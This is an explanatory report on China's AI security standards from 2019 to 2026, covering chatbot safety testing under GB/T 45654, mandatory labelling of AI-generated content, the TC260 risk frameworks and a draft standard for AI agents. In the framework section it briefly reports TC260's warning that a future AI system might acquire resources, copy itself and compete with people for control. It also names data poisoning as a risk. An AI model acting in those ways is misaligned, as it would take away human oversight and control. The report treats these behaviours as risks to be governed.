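| Assessment of AI risk-management capability | An electronics industry association | Published |

In May 2023, more than three years after the first edition, China still had not published any national standard in this group. The machine learning standard was close to publication, and the drafters call it the country's first national standard for AI security. A draft for comment, TC260's *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021), combines guidelines for developers with procedures for assessing how vulnerable an algorithm is to cyberattack.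 The 2019 system kept such requirements and tests in separate parts.

A second list in the annex has 29 Chinese standards and projects directly related to AI. Judging by their titles, 22 concern face recognition or other biometrics. Most of the finished work was still in biometrics, the field where TC260 had been strongest in 2019.

Neither white paper sets a date for any of the standards it proposes. The papers refer to urgent needs and to speeding up work, which gives only an order of priority. The government's 2020 guidelines, however, called for preliminary research on more than 20 key standards to be complete by 2021 and for a first version of the whole AI standards system to be in place by 2023. Those deadlines covered AI standards of every kind, so they do not show when any particular security standard was due.

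## Which planned standards were written, and how they came to bind

China issued its first national standard for AI security about three months after the second white paper. SAMR and SAC's *Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023) appeared on 6 August 2023 and took effect on 1 March 2024. (SAMR is the State Administration for Market Regulation, which issues national standards together with SAC.)

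The next standards took much longer. On 25 April 2025 SAMR and SAC issued three standards for generative AI, which took effect on 1 November 2025: *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) and *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). A standard for AI computing platforms followed on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing Platforms*.

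The table pairs the seven priorities of 2019 and the drafts named in 2023 with the closest later document.

| Planned standard | Closest later document | Date and status | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning model trustworthiness (2019); assessment of machine learning algorithms (2023) | GB/T 42888-2023 | In force since 1 March 2024 | 2023: same title. 2019: inferred from the subject |
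| Dataset security (2019); generative AI training data (2023) | GB/T 45652-2025 | In force since 1 November 2025 | 2023: same title. 2019: inferred, generative AI only |
| Data labelling security (2019); human annotation for generative AI (2023) | GB/T 45674-2025 | In force since 1 November 2025 | 2023: nearly the same title. 2019: inferred, generative AI only |
| Security reference framework (2019); AI computing platforms (2023) | GB/T 45958-2025 | In force since 1 February 2026 | 2023: same title. 2019: inferred, platforms only |
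| Open-source framework security (2019) | A clause of GB/T 45654-2025 on auditing development frameworks | In force since 1 November 2025 | Inferred, partial |
| Application security guide (2019) | TC260 practice guide on AI application security | Draft for comment, January 2026 | Inferred |
| Security service capability (2019) | A standard for rating an organisation's AI security capability | Cited without a number in the January 2026 draft guide | Inferred, weak |
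| Deep synthesis (2023) | The draft of that name | Still in drafting in December 2024 | Same title |
| Automated decisions using personal information (2023) | The draft of that name | Out for comment in August 2023 | Same title |

The standards planned in 2019 match the published ones less closely because the 2019 plan covered all AI, while the new standards on data and annotation cover only generative AI. A company that trains a classifier for road signs can use the 2023 standard to assess its algorithm, but the 2025 rules on training data were not written for such models. The 2023 white paper described the annotation standard as covering human annotation, but the standard's published title refers to data annotation, which the companion standard on AI services defines as manual or automatic.

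These matches do not prove that the white papers led to the standards. By 2023 several of the drafts were already TC260 projects, so the second white paper partly announced work in progress. The overlap in people is better evidence of continuity. Yao Xiangzhen and Hao Chunliang, who both helped write the 2023 white paper, head the list of drafters of GB/T 45654, and about ten other names appear in both documents. Yao and Hao also head the list of drafters of TC260's draft guide to AI application security (2026).

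### What a chatbot has to pass

GB/T 45654 is the clearest example of how a recommended standard gains force. The rule behind it is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. This would normally cover a chatbot open to the public.

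The Interim Measures needed a technical text to say what an assessment should test, and TC260 had a draft ready by October 2023. It published the finished version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as a technical document on 29 February 2024. A draft national standard followed in May 2024 and the final one in April 2025. SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), as CSET translates the title of GB/T 45654, is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation. For a company preparing a chatbot, its main requirements work as follows:

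1. The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it. A source can be a website domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use the source.
2. It samples the data again after collection and applies the same 5% limit.
3. It filters all the remaining data with keywords, classification models or manual checks.
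4. It trains and examines its annotators. Nobody may review their own annotations, and at least one reviewer must approve every item of data meant to make the model safer.
5. It tests the model's answers. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 types of risk listed in an appendix.
6. The model must refuse questions that are plainly extreme or plainly designed to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

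In a sample of 1,000 web pages, 50 bad pages would be acceptable and 51 would rule out the source. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 900 would have to be clean. The 90% threshold applies to what the model produces before any other processing, so a company cannot meet it by adding a filter. The sixth requirement prevents a chatbot from passing the fifth by refusing every question.

Much of the list of risks concerns what people may publish in China. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the prohibitions in an early draft of the list generally matched China's existing rules on online content. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* points out that the draft companion standard on training data treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of security. GB/T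 45654 also calls on companies to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Laboratories can therefore now measure at least part of the risk to online ideological security that the 2023 white paper raised.

If the CAC judges filings by the tests in GB/T 45654, a company that ignores the standard will struggle to launch a chatbot. In December 2024, SESEC expected that standards written to support the Interim Measures would very likely become mandatory.

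CSET is less sure about the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Its doubt probably applies more to the requirements that are hard to check. A regulator can repeat the test of answers by questioning the chatbot, but would find it much harder to check whether a company obtained consent from the people whose personal information is in its training data, which the standard also requires. Few companies could show that they had asked everyone whose information appears in data gathered from millions of web pages.

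The companies that must meet the standard helped write it, as they had with the white papers. The 41 drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, and newer developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax. IBM's Chinese subsidiary, which worked on both white papers, is not among them.

### Labelling, where the standard itself is mandatory

*Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (GB 45438-2025) is a mandatory national standard. SAMR and SAC issued it on 28 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 September. It covers explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file for software to read. Unlike GB/T 45654, this standard binds chatbot companies to its labelling method regardless of what the CAC asks for when they file.

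TC260 issued an advisory practice guide on labelling in 2023, and labelling became mandatory about two years later. It may have been easier to make mandatory than the rest because an inspector can see whether a label is there, while assessing 31 types of risk takes a lot of judgement. The mandatory standard covers only part of the planned deep-synthesis standard's purpose, because the 2022 regulation on deep synthesis also requires security assessments.

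These standards answer much of the main outside criticism, SESEC's conclusion in December 2024 that the Interim Measures lacked enough supporting technical standards. Besides Articles 7 and 8, SESEC had matched standards to Article 12, on labelling, and Article 17, on assessment and filing. Of the TC260 standards on its list, only the 2023 algorithm standard, which it placed under Article 17, was finished at the time. SAMR and SAC issued the others within five months. But CSET's question of whether companies will follow the standards remains open.

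Zhu and colleagues (2023) looked at AI standards of all kinds in an earlier study, *我国人工智能领域关键通用技术标准化研究*. They found China ahead of other countries in some areas but thought the work was uneven and its theoretical basis weak. The security standards since then have also been uneven, with generative AI receiving most of the attention.

### Three versions of a risk framework

The white papers classified the risks of AI and planned the standards needed to address them. TC260 has since used a separate document for each task.

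The first is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, released on 9 September 2024 to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. It divides risks into those inside the technology (models and algorithms, data, and systems) and those that arise in use (network, physical, cognitive and ethical). It proposes countermeasures for both kinds but, like the white papers, is not binding.

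Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. In the preface, TC260 said that AI had advanced faster than expected, citing reasoning models and small, capable open-source models that almost anyone could run. The main changes, described in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), were a new governance principle of preventing loss of control and a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which calls for ultimate human control and value alignment. TC260 also warns that a future system might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. Both white papers had largely omitted this risk.

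The new version also has a category for wider effects on society, including falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on human-like products, and AI's growing use of electricity, land and water. The 2019 white paper included the first two, as unemployment and companion robots, but the 2023 one left them out. The new version also restores data poisoning, which the 2023 paper had omitted too, and defines it in the glossary.

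TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. National Business Daily's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026) reports that the new version keeps the sequence of risk classification, technical response and governance, and updates all three. Its guiding principle is to strengthen risk awareness and keep AI secure and controllable. The announcement does not list the risks that TC260 added or changed.

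A framework like this matters mainly through the documents that apply it. Under TC260's draft guide to AI application security, organisations should use version 2.0 to identify their risks. At the planning stage, they should apply the principle of human control by providing for one-click takeover by a person, rollback to an earlier software version, and emergency shutdown. They also rate the planned application on a five-level scale from low risk to "especially major" risk, and everyone who builds or runs it must have a security capability rating at least as high. If a hospital's diagnostic system is rated at level three, for example, a supplier rated at level two has to improve or be replaced.

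This draft keeps parts of the 2019 proposal for early warning. Organisations are to prepare plans for monitoring, warning and emergency response, and TC260 has a separate practice guide on emergencies in generative AI services. However, the 2019 proposal called for a common catalogue of highly dangerous technologies and products. Under the draft guide, each organisation grades its own application, so a danger that builds up across many organisations could still go unnoticed.

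### The chart of standards

TC260 put the draft AI Security Standards System V1.0 out for comment from 26 January to 21 February 2025, with an annex that matches standards to the risks in the first Framework, according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025). By SESEC's count at the time, TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, one technical document and three guides, and was working on eight more texts.

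China's national guidelines for AI standards have kept a branch for security. The 2020 guidelines used the same six parts as the 2019 white paper. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued with the CAC and two other bodies, combined security and governance into one of seven branches of AI standards. The security half still closely resembles the 2019 plan. TC260's own chart, as SESEC described it in December 2024, differs more from that plan.

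| 2019 white paper | Security in the 2024 national guidelines | TC260's chart, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Basic security | Basic and general standards |
| Data, algorithms and models | Data, algorithms and models | Foundational support, including data security |
| Technology and systems | Networks, technology and systems | Foundational support (systems); key technologies, including agents |
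| Management and services | Management and services | Security management, including supply chains |
| Testing and evaluation | Testing and evaluation | No group of its own |
| Products and applications | Products and applications | Products and applications |
| None | Security labelling and content identifiers | Key technologies, including generated content |

TC260's chart had 43 current and planned projects, few enough for one committee to manage. Losing a separate group for testing may not matter much, because GB/T 45654 contains both requirements and test methods. Its appendix on methods takes up more than half of the English translation.

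TC260 does not seem to have finalized the chart. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft "Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)"* records no step after the consultation closed, and TC260's new working group on AI security was still discussing a framework for its standards in spring 2026.

The 2024 guidelines set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 for AI as a whole. Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026) reports that a vice minister of the MIIT said in August 2026 that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards. That total covers much more than security and does not show how many were new since 2024.

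### Agents, companions and sector guides

TC260 launched that working group, WG9, at its meetings in Zhuhai between 31 March and 3 April 2026. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs it. Its 89 members include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

Two of WG9's projects are mandatory standards. One deals with AI agents, programs that can use other software to carry out tasks for a person. The CAC proposed it, and the telecommunications company China Mobile leads the drafting. The draft covers an agent's permissions, the tools it may call, human intervention in high-risk operations, logging, and emergency shutdown. These controls govern a system's actions, whereas GB/T 45654 mostly covers a model's training data and output.

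Some of those consulted objected that the technology was immature, that nobody had clearly defined an "intelligent agent", and that binding rules could hold back innovation. The lack of a definition is a serious problem, because a company has to know whether a mandatory standard applies to it. The objection about maturity is consistent with the 2019 white paper, which gave priority to mature technologies. But an agent with access to someone's files or bank account can do damage before experts agree on a definition.

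The other mandatory standard covers AI services that imitate human personality and conversation. It accompanies a CAC regulation issued in April 2026, and WG9's leaders expect approval in April 2027. The drafters have debated users' over-reliance on AI, the deletion of a service's memories of a user, and the protection of children. The 2019 white paper raised over-reliance in its passage on companion robots but proposed no standard for it.

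TC260's data security group has taken up the protection of what users type in, a need that the 2023 white paper identified but left to preliminary research. Under a proposal introduced in Zhuhai, services would offer a privacy mode that keeps conversations out of training and long-term storage. Users could also refuse the use of their data for training through a switch no more than four clicks away.

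On 18 July 2026 WG9 met again to discuss the agent standard and six guidance documents on AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. Members voted on releasing the six guidance documents for public comment, according to a July 2026 report on Sina.
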